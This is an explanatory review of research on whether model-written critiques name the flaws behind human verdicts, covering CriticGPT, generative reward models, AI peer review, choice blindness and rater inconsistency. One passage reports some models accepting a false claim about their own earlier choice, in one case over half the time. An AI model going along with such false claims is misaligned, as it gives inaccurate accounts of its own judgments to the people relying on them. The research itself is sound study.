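# Do model-written critiques identify the flaws that drive human judgments?

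## What a model-written critique is, and the different ways it can be right

A critique is a text that names flaws, and sometimes merits, in a piece of work, such as an answer to a question, a computer program, a letter, or a scientific paper. Language models now write many critiques, as people do, and "critic" here means either one. A critique often comes with a verdict, which is an overall judgment of quality such as a score, a choice between two answers, or a decision to accept or reject.

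The main attraction of a critique is that it gives people something to check or repair, which a bare verdict does not. Suppose a person rejects an answer and a model then writes a paragraph about what is wrong with it. The paragraph looks like an explanation of the rejection, but it may list real faults that the person never noticed or did not mind. Whether a critique is true, whether it is useful, and whether it identifies the flaws that drove a human judgment are therefore three separate questions.

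### What goes into a critic and what comes out

A critic needs both the work and the task it was meant to fulfill. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that takes a question and an answer and writes comments, each attached to a passage of the answer. In the paper's worked example, the task is to write a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer tests whether the file's path starts with the name of the safe directory. CriticGPT comments that this test is insecure because a user can get around it with a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location) or a directory with a similar name, and it recommends a more robust function. Most critiques include a location, a complaint and a reason, in varying detail, and sometimes a remedy.

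### Three uses

OpenAI built CriticGPT to help human raters. Developers train many assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The method therefore depends on how well people judge the answers. OpenAI's contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took around fifty minutes to critique one answer. In some trials, the researchers pre-filled the contractors' forms with CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often reworded one or added their own, so CriticGPT's comments largely determined the topics of the finished critique.

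A generative reward model judges responses in place of a human rater. It learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a question, two responses and a label for the response that a person preferred. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with the older scalar reward model, which outputs only a number for each response. A generative reward model writes a critique comparing the two responses and then picks one, and developers use its choices to train other models. In its own training, it is usually rewarded for picking the response that the person preferred. With only two responses to pick from, a correct choice is weak evidence of a sound critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The model chose the right answer for its better structure and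 wrote that both answers were factually correct. The human critique favored the same answer because the other one contained historical errors.

Critics also review code and papers. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) collects 54,713 comments that three coding agents, Copilot, Cursor and Codex, left on proposed changes to 341 Python projects on GitHub. One comment flagged an unnecessary use of sudo, the command that runs a program with administrator rights, and the developer acted on it. Another comment included a detailed explanation, but the developer rejected the comment as incorrect.

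The largest trial so far of model-written reviews of papers took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labeled AI review alongside their human reviews. The system read each paper as a PDF and made separate passes over its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and revised it. The finished review contained a synopsis, strengths, weaknesses and references, but no score or recommendation, so any verdict that it explains is a human reviewer's.

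### Five properties of a critique

**Validity** is whether the flaw a critique names is really in the work. Someone can check this by running the program, looking up the fact or rereading the paragraph. The check is easiest with a planted flaw, which researchers insert on purpose so that they know the right critique in advance. OpenAI's contractors planted bugs in code and described each one as if they had caught it in review. If the flaw isn't there, the critique has invented it, and papers often call it "hallucinated". A valid critique can still be a nitpick, a point too minor to affect a reasonable verdict. Wang and colleagues give an example in which two messages respond to a friend who has lost a job. The model's critique was that "I'm so sorry to hear" might sound too somber, while the human critique was that the other message played down the friend's pain with forced cheer.

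**Faithfulness to the human verdict** is the extent to which a critique names the decisive flaws, in proportion to their effect on the verdict. A decisive flaw is one whose removal would change the person's verdict, whether or not the person mentions it. Researchers can test this directly by repairing one flaw, leaving everything else unchanged, and asking for the verdict again. More often, they compare the critique with stated reasons, which are the reasons people write down for their verdicts. This comparison is indirect and can mislead, because people misreport what influenced them.

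The repair experiment can miss decisive flaws if it repairs only one at a time. Suppose a reader would reject a letter for its tone alone, and also for its wrong date alone. Repairing just one of these flaws leaves the letter rejected, so neither appears decisive. The experimenter also has to repair both together.

**Faithfulness to the critic's own verdict** is how far a critique reports what produced the critic's score or choice. It does not depend on what humans think of the work. Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, studied models that mark the faulty passages in a text, explain each fault, rate its severity and then score the whole text. They edited the explanations, for instance by raising every fault's severity, and had the model produce the score again. If the score stays the same when the faults are rated more severe,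 it probably did not depend on them, unless it was already at the bottom of the scale.

**Helpfulness** is how much a critique improves a later result, such as a revision or a reviewer's accuracy. Measuring it requires comparing that result with and without the critique. Cynthia and colleagues used a simpler proxy, counting a comment as useful if a person marked its thread as resolved or replied that the problem was fixed. Of 53,086 comments, 37,512 met that standard. A developer may resolve a comment because it is right, because complying takes no effort, or to reduce the number of open threads. The count therefore approximates helpfulness, but it doesn't show what would have led the developer to reject the change.

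**Persuasiveness** is how far a critique moves a reader's verdict, whether or not the critique is valid. Researchers measure it by comparing the verdicts of readers who saw the critique with those of readers who did not, ideally including some critiques that describe invented flaws. Asking readers whether a critique changed their minds is easier but gives weaker evidence. Of the committee members who answered the AAAI-26 survey, 13.8% reported that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed.

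A single rating of critique quality mixes these properties. McAleese and colleagues illustrated the problem with two critiques of the same faulty program. The first correctly described a serious bug but added a false claim, and the second made two quibbles. To avoid simply calling one better, they had contractors rate separately whether a critique missed any clear and severe issue, whether it caught a particular known bug, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how helpful it was overall.

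The rating for catching a known bug measured two things. Some of the bugs were planted, and catching those shows that the critic can find real errors. The others were clear issues that an earlier rater had pointed out when giving an answer a low score. A critique that catches one of these matches a reason the rater gave, which is closer to being faithful to the human verdict.

### "Faithful" and "plausible" in interpretability research

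Interpretability research, the study of how models arrive at their outputs, uses some of the same words in a narrower sense. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. They note that others call plausibility "persuasiveness." Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, keeps this distinction and adds utility, or whether the explanation helps users reach their goals. In this literature's sense, a faithful critique accurately represents the reasoning behind the critic's own verdict. The literature has no word for faithfulness to the human verdict, because the reasoning being explained is always the model's.

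Jacovi and Goldberg use a thought experiment to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. In it, a system explains a model's answers by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong, so the highlighting is unrelated to how the model decided. Users find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they trust the model more when it is right and do better at their task.

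They conclude that human opinions of an explanation measure its plausibility and cannot establish its faithfulness. Much of that also applies when the verdict being explained is a person's. Showing a rater a critique and asking "Is this why you rejected it?" measures whether the critique convinces the rater. Collecting the rater's verdicts on repaired versions of the work also relies on human judgment, but the rater judges the work without seeing the critique.

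They also want faithfulness measured by degree, because every explanation simplifies. A critique that lists the decisive flaw sixth, after five minor ones, is then less faithful than one that opens with it. They point out that tests which erase part of a model's input and observe the output assume that each part contributes independently, which they do not endorse. This assumption fails for the letter with two faults, since either fault is sufficient on its own.

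### One refund email, five critiques

An invented example shows the five properties separately. A shop clerk drafts an email to a customer whose kettle arrived broken. The shop allows thirty days for returns, but the draft sets a deadline of fourteen. The tone is cold, with no apology, and the clerk has misspelled "receive" as "recieve". A supervisor refuses to send the draft and writes on it, "Careless. Check your spelling."

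Suppose we know how the supervisor would respond to each corrected version of the email. She still refuses to send it when the spelling is corrected. She also refuses when the deadline is corrected, because she never checked it. She sends the email when the tone is warmer, even though the deadline is still wrong. The tone is therefore the decisive flaw, although she gave the spelling as her reason. The wrong deadline played no part in her refusal, but it could cause the customer to lose the refund.

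Five critics each give the draft a low score and write one line about it. A line counts as faithful to the critic's verdict if the score rises when someone deletes the complaint and has the critic score the email again. It is helpful if the clerk, revising with that line alone, gives the customer the right deadline. It is persuasive if it changes the minds of most colleagues who would have sent the draft.

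| Critique | Valid | Faithful to the supervisor's verdict | Faithful to the critic's own verdict | Helpful | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The return deadline should be thirty days, not fourteen." | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The tone is cold for a customer with a broken kettle." | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| "'Recieve' is a spelling mistake." | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| "Shop rules forbid refunds on kettles." | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
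| "There is no return deadline." | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The deadline critique is wrong about why the supervisor refused, though most people would call it the best of the five. The tone critique is right about her refusal but does badly by the other measures. Its critic marks down any short email, so it would have given a low score even without the complaint about tone. Colleagues treat coldness as a matter of taste, and the clerk adds an apology but leaves the wrong date in place. Whether a critique is helpful depends on which result someone chooses to improve. If that result had been the supervisor's approval of the revision, the tone critique would have been the only helpful one.

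The spelling critique matches the supervisor's note exactly but doesn't explain her decision. The critic misread the shop's rules when scoring the line about kettles, so its complaint gives the real reason for the critic's score, even though it cites a rule that doesn't exist. Colleagues who don't remember the rules believe it. They can see that the complaint about a missing deadline is false, because the date is in the email. The clerk still rewrites the sentence in response, and looks up the policy while doing so and puts in thirty days.

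Real critiques usually make several points, and researchers score them with precision and recall. Precision is the share of the critique's points that appear on a reference list, and recall is the share of the reference list that the critique covers. Both scores depend on the list, so they mean little unless the reader knows which one was used. Suppose a sixth critic criticizes the email's deadline, tone and spelling. Against the flaws that are really in the email, precision and recall are both 3/3. Against the decisive flaws, a list that contains only the tone, precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/1. Against the supervisor's stated reason, which is the spelling, the scores are again 1/3 and 1/1.

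Long critiques do well on recall. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but that longer critiques were also more likely to contain nitpicks and invented flaws. Those extra complaints should lower precision, but under some definitions they don't. Li and colleagues start from a list of key points that a good critique should cover and label each one as matched, missing or incorrect. They define precision as *m*/(*m* + *e*) and recall as *m*/(*m* + *u* + *e*), where *m*, *u* and *e* are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. Neither formula counts complaints that match nothing on the list, so adding ten nitpicks to a critique that covers the list doesn't lower its scores.

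### When the person's reason is a bad one

In another version of the story, the supervisor refuses to send the email because a trainee wrote it, though she would have sent the same text from a senior colleague. A critique faithful to her verdict has to give that reason. But it is worthless as criticism of the email, because who wrote the text is not a flaw in it and no revision can change that.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which count in favor of an action, from motivating reasons, which a person acts on. Suppose a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity. That gives a finance minister a good reason to introduce it, but she may do so because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. If the trainee's name sways the supervisor, a faithful critique gives that motivating reason, whereas a good critique of the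 email gives normative reasons for or against sending it.

The motivating reason may even be false. A supervisor might reject the email because she misread a correct date. A critique that gave her reason would have to name a flaw the email doesn't have.

The trainee has counterparts in real peer review. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. In the main comparison, the invitations named no author, and the manuscript carried Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither. Reviewers recommended rejection in 23% of reports when they saw Smith's name, 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw Inoua's. They also rated the conclusions as better supported by the data when they saw Smith's name, although the paper was the same. So a reviewer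 who saw Inoua's name could sincerely complain that the data didn't support the conclusions well.

The experiment compares groups, so nobody can identify the individual reports in which the name changed the recommendation. But for the additional rejections under Inoua's name, the faithful critique is that the author is unknown. An editor who wants to learn how reviewers decide needs to know that, although a good critique of the paper would leave it out.

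Developers of generative reward models face the same choice. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) want their model to judge by the "right differences" between two responses, which must both bear on the human preference and count as valid evidence for it. Their procedure treats length and formatting as immaterial unless the question asks for them, and it discards any training example whose final choice disagrees with the human label. This is a sensible way to keep a reward model from favoring long answers. But when a person preferred an answer only for its length, the training data will either attribute that choice to a reason the procedure accepts as valid or omit the example.

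## What drives a human verdict, and whether people can report it

Benchmarks that compare critiques with stated reasons rely on people to report why they rejected an answer. But psychologists have found that people can give sincere, detailed reasons that had nothing to do with their choice.

### Sincere reasons that are wrong

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly.

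People also credited influences that had no effect. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who read the description believed it had added to the impact. In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked him, which made his accent seem more irritating, although it was the same in both versions. They believed instead that the accent had made them like him less. A reader who dislikes a piece of writing may likewise find extra faults because of that dislike and then cite them as its cause.

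Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgment mostly by asking what would plausibly cause it, so their explanations are right when the real cause is an obvious one. The researchers acknowledged that shoppers in the stockings study may have denied the position effect to avoid looking silly, and that position may have been only one of several causes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that skeptics who cite the study misidentify what people would be introspecting about.

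Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to study how individuals explain their choices. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. For three of the fifteen pairs, they secretly handed over the other photograph. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. They explained the swapped choices as confidently and in as much detail as their real ones, sometimes citing a feature that only the substituted face had. The researchers named this effect choice blindness.

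### Choice blindness in preference annotation

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on people labeling preference pairs. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic preference dataset. After ten of their choices, they saw a new page with a single response, labeled as the one they had selected, and were asked why they chose it. On four of those ten pages, it was the response they had rejected. Nothing else on the page, such as a side-by-side view or a label identifying the original response, could reveal the swap.

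Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. Wu then sorted the justifications by which response they described.

| Justification | What the participant wrote about | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% |
| Recalled | The response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Accepted | The response they had rejected | 42 | 21.0% |
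| Generic | Nothing specific to either response | 71 | 35.5% |

One accepted justification concerned why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant had picked an answer that traced the name to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate."

The 42 accepted justifications cannot be the reasons for the original choices. But the 69 recalled ones, which are 62% of the justifications for unreported swaps excluding generic remarks, described the response that the participant had really chosen. This suggests that people often remembered something about their choice even when they didn't object to the swap. A justification can still describe the chosen response without giving the reason for the choice. One participant liked the extra detail about what Columbus wanted, which was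 in the chosen response, but nobody checked whether the participant would have chosen that response without the detail.

The experiment doesn't show how often people's written reasons are wrong when no response has been swapped. Justifications for unnoticed swaps were about as long as ordinary ones and took about as much time, so a fluent justification is poor evidence that its author remembers the decision. An ordinary justification may still be correct, because the page shows the response the person chose, and rereading it may remind them of what they liked. But rereading may also suggest a merit they hadn't considered when choosing.

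Several features of the study made swaps easy to miss. The responses were short and unfamiliar, and participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, barely above chance, so many pairs were probably close calls. Professional annotators often keep both responses in view, which would make a swap easier to notice. Some participants may also have noticed a swap without saying so, since nine described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward though they had not objected to any swap. The sorting of justifications is also uncertain because language models did most of it, with a manual check. A second round of model raters reclassified 13 justifications while auditing the accepted group.

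Wu ran a version of the test on fifteen models released in 2024 and 2025. Each model chose a response and explained why, and Wu then calmly told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Some relied on their own written explanation to catch the error. When DeepSeek-R1 had stated its choice without an explanation, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

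### When people know what they value

People can be much more accurate about what they generally look for. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between movies. The options varied on nine attributes, such as a home's size or a movie's plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for movies, where 1 would be a perfect match. Other people, who saw all of a participant's choices and earned money for guessing the weights correctly, were less accurate than the participant, which suggests that participants had some introspective access beyond what they could infer from their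 own behavior.

People's stated priorities matched their choices less closely when the choice was between schools. In one study in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, the importance people assigned to a school's attributes had an average correlation of only 0.39 with the weights fitted to their choices. If they had followed their stated weights, 16.4% of their 2,828 choices would have been different.

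Annotators have a harder task than the people choosing homes in these experiments. They get no list of attributes, and they have to explain one choice between two texts rather than a pattern across a hundred choices. An annotator who says "It was clearer" may accurately describe what they usually value and still be wrong about why they chose that text.

### Errors that raters overlook, and wording that sways them

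Researchers can avoid relying on self-reports by having different people judge quality and mark errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo did this in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023) with 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by models of that time. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. Another group marked which of ten types of error it contained. The researchers then fitted a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the score.

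Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores the most. Factual errors and inconsistency (misrepresenting information in the request) lowered them much less. Four types of error, including harmful content and poor grammar, had no weight in the regression, but each appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts, so the study provides little evidence of how much raters mind them.

Factual errors may have a low weight because raters notice them and do not mind, or because raters never notice them. In either case, a critique that leads with a factual error may be like the one about the refund deadline, valid and helpful but wrong about what lowered the score. The weight may also be low because the people marking errors agreed less often about factual mistakes than about refusals, and an unreliable measure tends to receive a smaller weight in a regression.

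Tone affected which errors people reported. Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously, then compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own more careful checks of a sample of the texts. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors and inconsistencies in the assertive texts. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness ratings correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, but this doesn't show that assertive wording raised the scores, since better answers may also sound more assertive.

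These results make it harder to use raters' stated reasons as a standard for judging critiques. Suppose a rater marks down a hesitant answer and writes that it seems inaccurate. A critique that repeats this complaint will match the stated reason. But if the answer is accurate and seemed wrong because of its hesitant tone, the critique is incorrect and also misses what drove the verdict.

The crowdworkers' error marks also showed something like the students' reaction to the cold teacher. Hosking and colleagues inserted answers that a model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though they had been told to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression led raters to see errors that weren't there. Separate ratings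 of an answer therefore may not measure separate causes of the verdict.

### Inferring what mattered from many choices

Another approach is to infer what drives people's verdicts from their choices rather than their explanations. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas point out in *From Weights to Words* (2026) that this is difficult because two options usually differ in many ways at once. If the winning answer is longer, friendlier and more accurate, we can't tell from that one choice which difference mattered. But across thousands of pairs, these differences occur in varying combinations, so a regression can estimate how much each one contributes.

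Researchers once had to decide in advance which differences to look for. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, find them automatically with a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns to represent complicated data using a limited set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, used the same design to compare people with model judges. Their procedure has four steps:

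1. A model turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Subtracting one embedding from the other gives a numerical description of how the two responses differ.
2. The autoencoder learns 32 features from many such differences.
3. A language model looks at the five pairs in which a feature is strongest and describes what they have in common, for instance that one response answers and the other refuses. Another model applies that description to 100 new pairs. If its answers match the feature well enough, the researchers treat the description as reliable.
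4. A regression predicts the choices from the features. The result for each feature is an estimate of how much it changes a response's chance of winning when length and the other features stay the same.

People reward different features in different settings. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while annotators in two other datasets disliked them. Users of LMArena, a website where visitors vote between anonymous models, tended to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. Few voters would give "it was willing to be toxic" as their reason, so this preference is easier to detect from their votes than from their explanations.

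Wedgwood and colleagues compared human choices in 27,734 pairs with those of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three models favored responses that stressed concrete structures and measurable processes, while people tended to favor those that stressed flexibility and uncertainty. Complying with a harmful request helped a response less with GPT-5.1 and Claude than with people, by about six percentage points. On questions about academic life, Reddit users preferred short, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 preferred long, formal ones. A critic that shares these preferences could fault an answer as vague or too casual when people liked it for those qualities.

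The method is a limited way to identify decisive flaws. Eighteen of the 32 features had reliable descriptions, and the full set predicted the models' choices only modestly, scoring 0.61 to 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Methods that learned directly from the choices scored 0.81 to 0.84 but produced at most six features with reliable descriptions, so much of what drove the choices remains hard to put into words. Wedgwood and colleagues also removed questions with an objectively correct answer, so the analysis provides little evidence about factual errors.

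Even an accurate weight is an average over many choices, so it can show that annotators in a dataset tend to dislike jokes, but not that a joke made a particular answer lose. The weight may also reflect an unmeasured quality that usually accompanies jokes. Confirming the cause in a single case requires a repair experiment, which removes the joke and tests whether the verdict changes.

### Raters who want different things

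Averages hide a further problem when raters disagree. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students each read 60 pairs of short stories. One story in each pair came from a model trained to reason at length before answering, and the other from a model without that training. The students chose the better story overall and on five dimensions, such as empathy and engagement. A panel of model judges rated the same stories on the five dimensions, and the story with the higher average counted as the panel's choice.

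People chose the reasoning model's story in 55.2% of their votes, while the model judges chose it in 59 of the 60 pairs, or 98.3%. The gap was widest for stories by DeepSeek's models, where the reasoning model got 42.9% of people's votes and the judges picked it 95% of the time. The judges had matched human ratings reasonably well on an older set of stories, with a correlation of 0.644, but that agreement did not carry over to closer comparisons between newer models.

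The readers barely agreed with one another. Two readers picked the same story about 52% of the time when choosing an overall favorite, and their individual rates of preferring the reasoning model ranged from 36.7% to 80%. To find out whether this was just carelessness, the researchers fitted a separate regression for each reader:

log-odds of preferring the reasoning model's story = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₅*x*₅

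Each *x* records which story the reader chose on one dimension, and each *b* is the weight of that dimension in the reader's overall choice. All seven readers agreed on three of the pairs. Two relied relatively heavily on engagement and authenticity, while two others gave substantial weight to most dimensions. These differences suggest that at least some of the disagreement came from differing priorities, although 60 choices per reader is little data for estimating six numbers. The readers also judged the stories overall and on each dimension together, so liking a story overall may have influenced how they rated its engagement.

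When seven readers agree this little, there is no single human verdict for a critique to explain. "The story never becomes engaging" may identify the decisive flaw for one reader and barely matter to another. A critique that fits the majority may fit very few individuals, and a different seven readers could easily produce another majority.

These personal differences show clearly only across many written reasons. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied four annotators who had labeled how the two sentences in a pair relate and explained their labels. A classifier could identify the annotator from a single label and explanation 57.3% of the time, against 25% for guessing. When 50 from the same annotator were averaged together, it was right 96.4% of the time. Annotators evidently have stable habits of judging and explaining, but consistently giving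 a certain reason doesn't show that the reason drives the choice.

### Verdicts with no preference behind them

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues draw on decades of survey research to argue that some ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback may not express a preference at all. Surveys often elicit "non-attitudes," answers from people who have no opinion but respond anyway. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Raters with steady preferences may also understand the question differently, for example by taking "helpful" to mean informative in one case and emotionally supportive in another.

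The researchers looked for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations with AI models, one annotator gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful requests are, one person gave a score of 100 to a request for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

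Across PRISM, about 20% of the similar pairs rated by the same person received scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the material was identical and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings. The classification also depends partly on whether the material seems to offer any basis for a preference, which helps explain why all the inconsistent ratings of generic greetings and similar content were classified as non-attitudes.

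Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such errors do not average out, because in PluriHarms the less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings. Removing those annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be partly a ceiling effect, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing these annotators would produce better reward models, and they accept that many comparisons, especially between clearly better and worse answers, reflect stable preferences.

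Critiques face a different problem when an annotator has a non-attitude, meaning no stable opinion, than when the annotator gives a mistaken reason. If someone rates a greeting 10 today and 100 next week, no flaw in the greeting explains the low score. A model can still write a plausible critique of the greeting, and the annotator might even agree.

### Whether asking for reasons makes raters more careful

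Asking raters to write reasons could still improve their verdicts. A rater who expects to explain a choice may read more closely, check facts and stop relying on tone. Nisbett and Wilson left open whether people could report more accurately if they knew in advance to watch their own thinking.

The available tests give this reply limited support. Johansson and colleagues found that people noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but even then, with dissimilar faces, they noticed no more than 27%. Wu's participants had to justify half of their choices, so they soon knew that an explanation might be required, and they still let 91% of the swaps pass. Wu notes that the requirement could have made people more attentive or just pushed them to write something. The study had no group without the requirement, so it can't separate these effects.

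Writing reasons can also make a judgment worse. In an experiment by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, some people wrote down why they liked or disliked a set of puzzles before rating them. Their ratings were worse at predicting how long they would later play with each puzzle than the ratings of people who had not written reasons. One explanation is that people wrote down the reasons that were easiest to put into words and then adjusted their ratings to match.

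It probably matters when raters are asked for their reasons, because a reason written after the choice can't have improved that choice. Wu suggests having raters commit to explicit criteria before they decide, and Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, examples and trained annotators. Either might make raters check facts they would otherwise skip. If it works, the written reasons should also become more accurate, because raters would be using those reasons to decide. But the reasons would explain a more deliberate verdict than the one an ordinary user reaches after a quick read. A critic that learned from them could still be wrong about why that user disliked the answer.

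## How often critics name the reasons people gave

The reasons people give for a judgment are an imperfect record of what drove it, but no other record covers thousands of judgments. In early 2026, three research groups used these reasons to test model critics. Each group had models choose the better of two responses and explain the choice, then compared the explanations with comments from people who had judged the same pair.

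All three groups used data from HelpSteer3, a dataset of more than 40,000 human-annotated samples that Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). Its questions cover general conversation, programming, science and several languages. The raters chose a response and also wrote comments, whereas most preference datasets record only the choice.

### Turning comments into a checklist

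Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, proposed the most detailed of the measures, called Rationale Consistency. It estimates how many of the raters' points a model also makes. The calculation has four steps:

1. GPT-5 rewrites three raters' comments on a pair as a checklist of separate complaints. It merges duplicates and drops praise, vague remarks and statements that contradict each other.
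2. The researchers keep the pairs whose checklists have three to seven points. Their benchmark has 1,000 pairs, with an average of 4.37 points each.
3. The model under test lists its reasons in order of importance and then chooses a response. Every model gives the same number of reasons, such as five, so that long lists have no advantage.
4. A grading model matches the two lists and scores each match from 0 to 1. A full score requires the same specific complaint with the same key evidence. A general remark, for instance that one story has a better plot, scores 0.

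Each human point can match only one of the model's reasons, and each reason only one point, so a single broad reason can't earn credit for several points. The final score is an average over all pairs:

Rationale Consistency = (1/*N*) × Σ (*S*ₖ / *n*ₖ)

Here *N* is the number of pairs, *n*ₖ is the number of human points for pair *k*, and *S*ₖ is the highest total any one-to-one matching can reach for that pair. The measure is recall with partial credit, so a model that fully matches one point on a four-point checklist, half matches another and misses the other two scores 1.5/4, or 0.375.

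The formula ignores the order of the model's reasons, so a critique that puts the most important flaw last scores as well as one that opens with it. It also weights a point made by only one rater the same as a point made by all three. With five reasons, a model can match at most five points on a seven-point checklist, so even a perfect critic would score below 1 overall.

The first step can remove the reason a rater gave for a choice. In one pair, the user had claimed that a minister named Geoffrey Hurd admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. One rater preferred the second response because it was "less subjective," but GPT-5 discarded this remark as a subjective evaluation. The finished checklist contained three complaints about the first response: it suggested without a source that another minister may have felt "mesmerized," it didn't refute the hypnosis claim, and it strayed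 into a discussion of metaphor.

The researchers checked 93 checklists by hand and found them faithful to the raters' comments. But a checklist can include every concrete complaint accurately and still leave out a vague impression that determined the rater's verdict.

### Two explanations of one choice

The paper's main example is a request for "powerful ads" for a product called Tips. The ads should mention playing a game in advance to relieve stress and stay within a "count limit" of 100. Response A has four numbered ads with hashtags. Response B has three short ads, described in their heading as fewer than 100 characters. People preferred B, and so did two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3. The researchers compared the models' reasons with the four points on the human checklist.

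| Human point | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the product name | No match | Match |
| A uses hashtags, which are inappropriate for ads | No match | No match |
| A's ads exceed 100 characters | No match | Match |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | No match | Match |
| **Score** | **0/4** | **3/4** |

o3-mini's reasons were about presentation. It credited B with addressing the limit in its heading, praised its use of emoji, and complained that A didn't separate its ads clearly, although A numbers them. The remark about the heading touches on the length limit, and the grading scale allows 0.25 for a partial mention, so a lenient grader might have given o3-mini 6% instead of zero. Still, the model relied on B's promise and didn't check the length of either response.

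o3 did check. It wrote that at least two of A's ads were 110 to 120 characters long, and this is right, since the four ads have 119, 105, 90 and 120 characters. It also noticed that A never mentions Tips.

The match on playing in advance is less clear-cut. o3 wrote that B "omits that wording" but follows the other constraints better. This is the same gap as in the human point, so it should count as a match. But the gap is a flaw in B, the response people preferred, so it can't be a reason for preferring B. If we count only the complaints about A, o3 matches two of three points and o3-mini still matches none. Rationale Consistency gives a critic credit for naming any flaw the raters listed, including flaws in the response they preferred.

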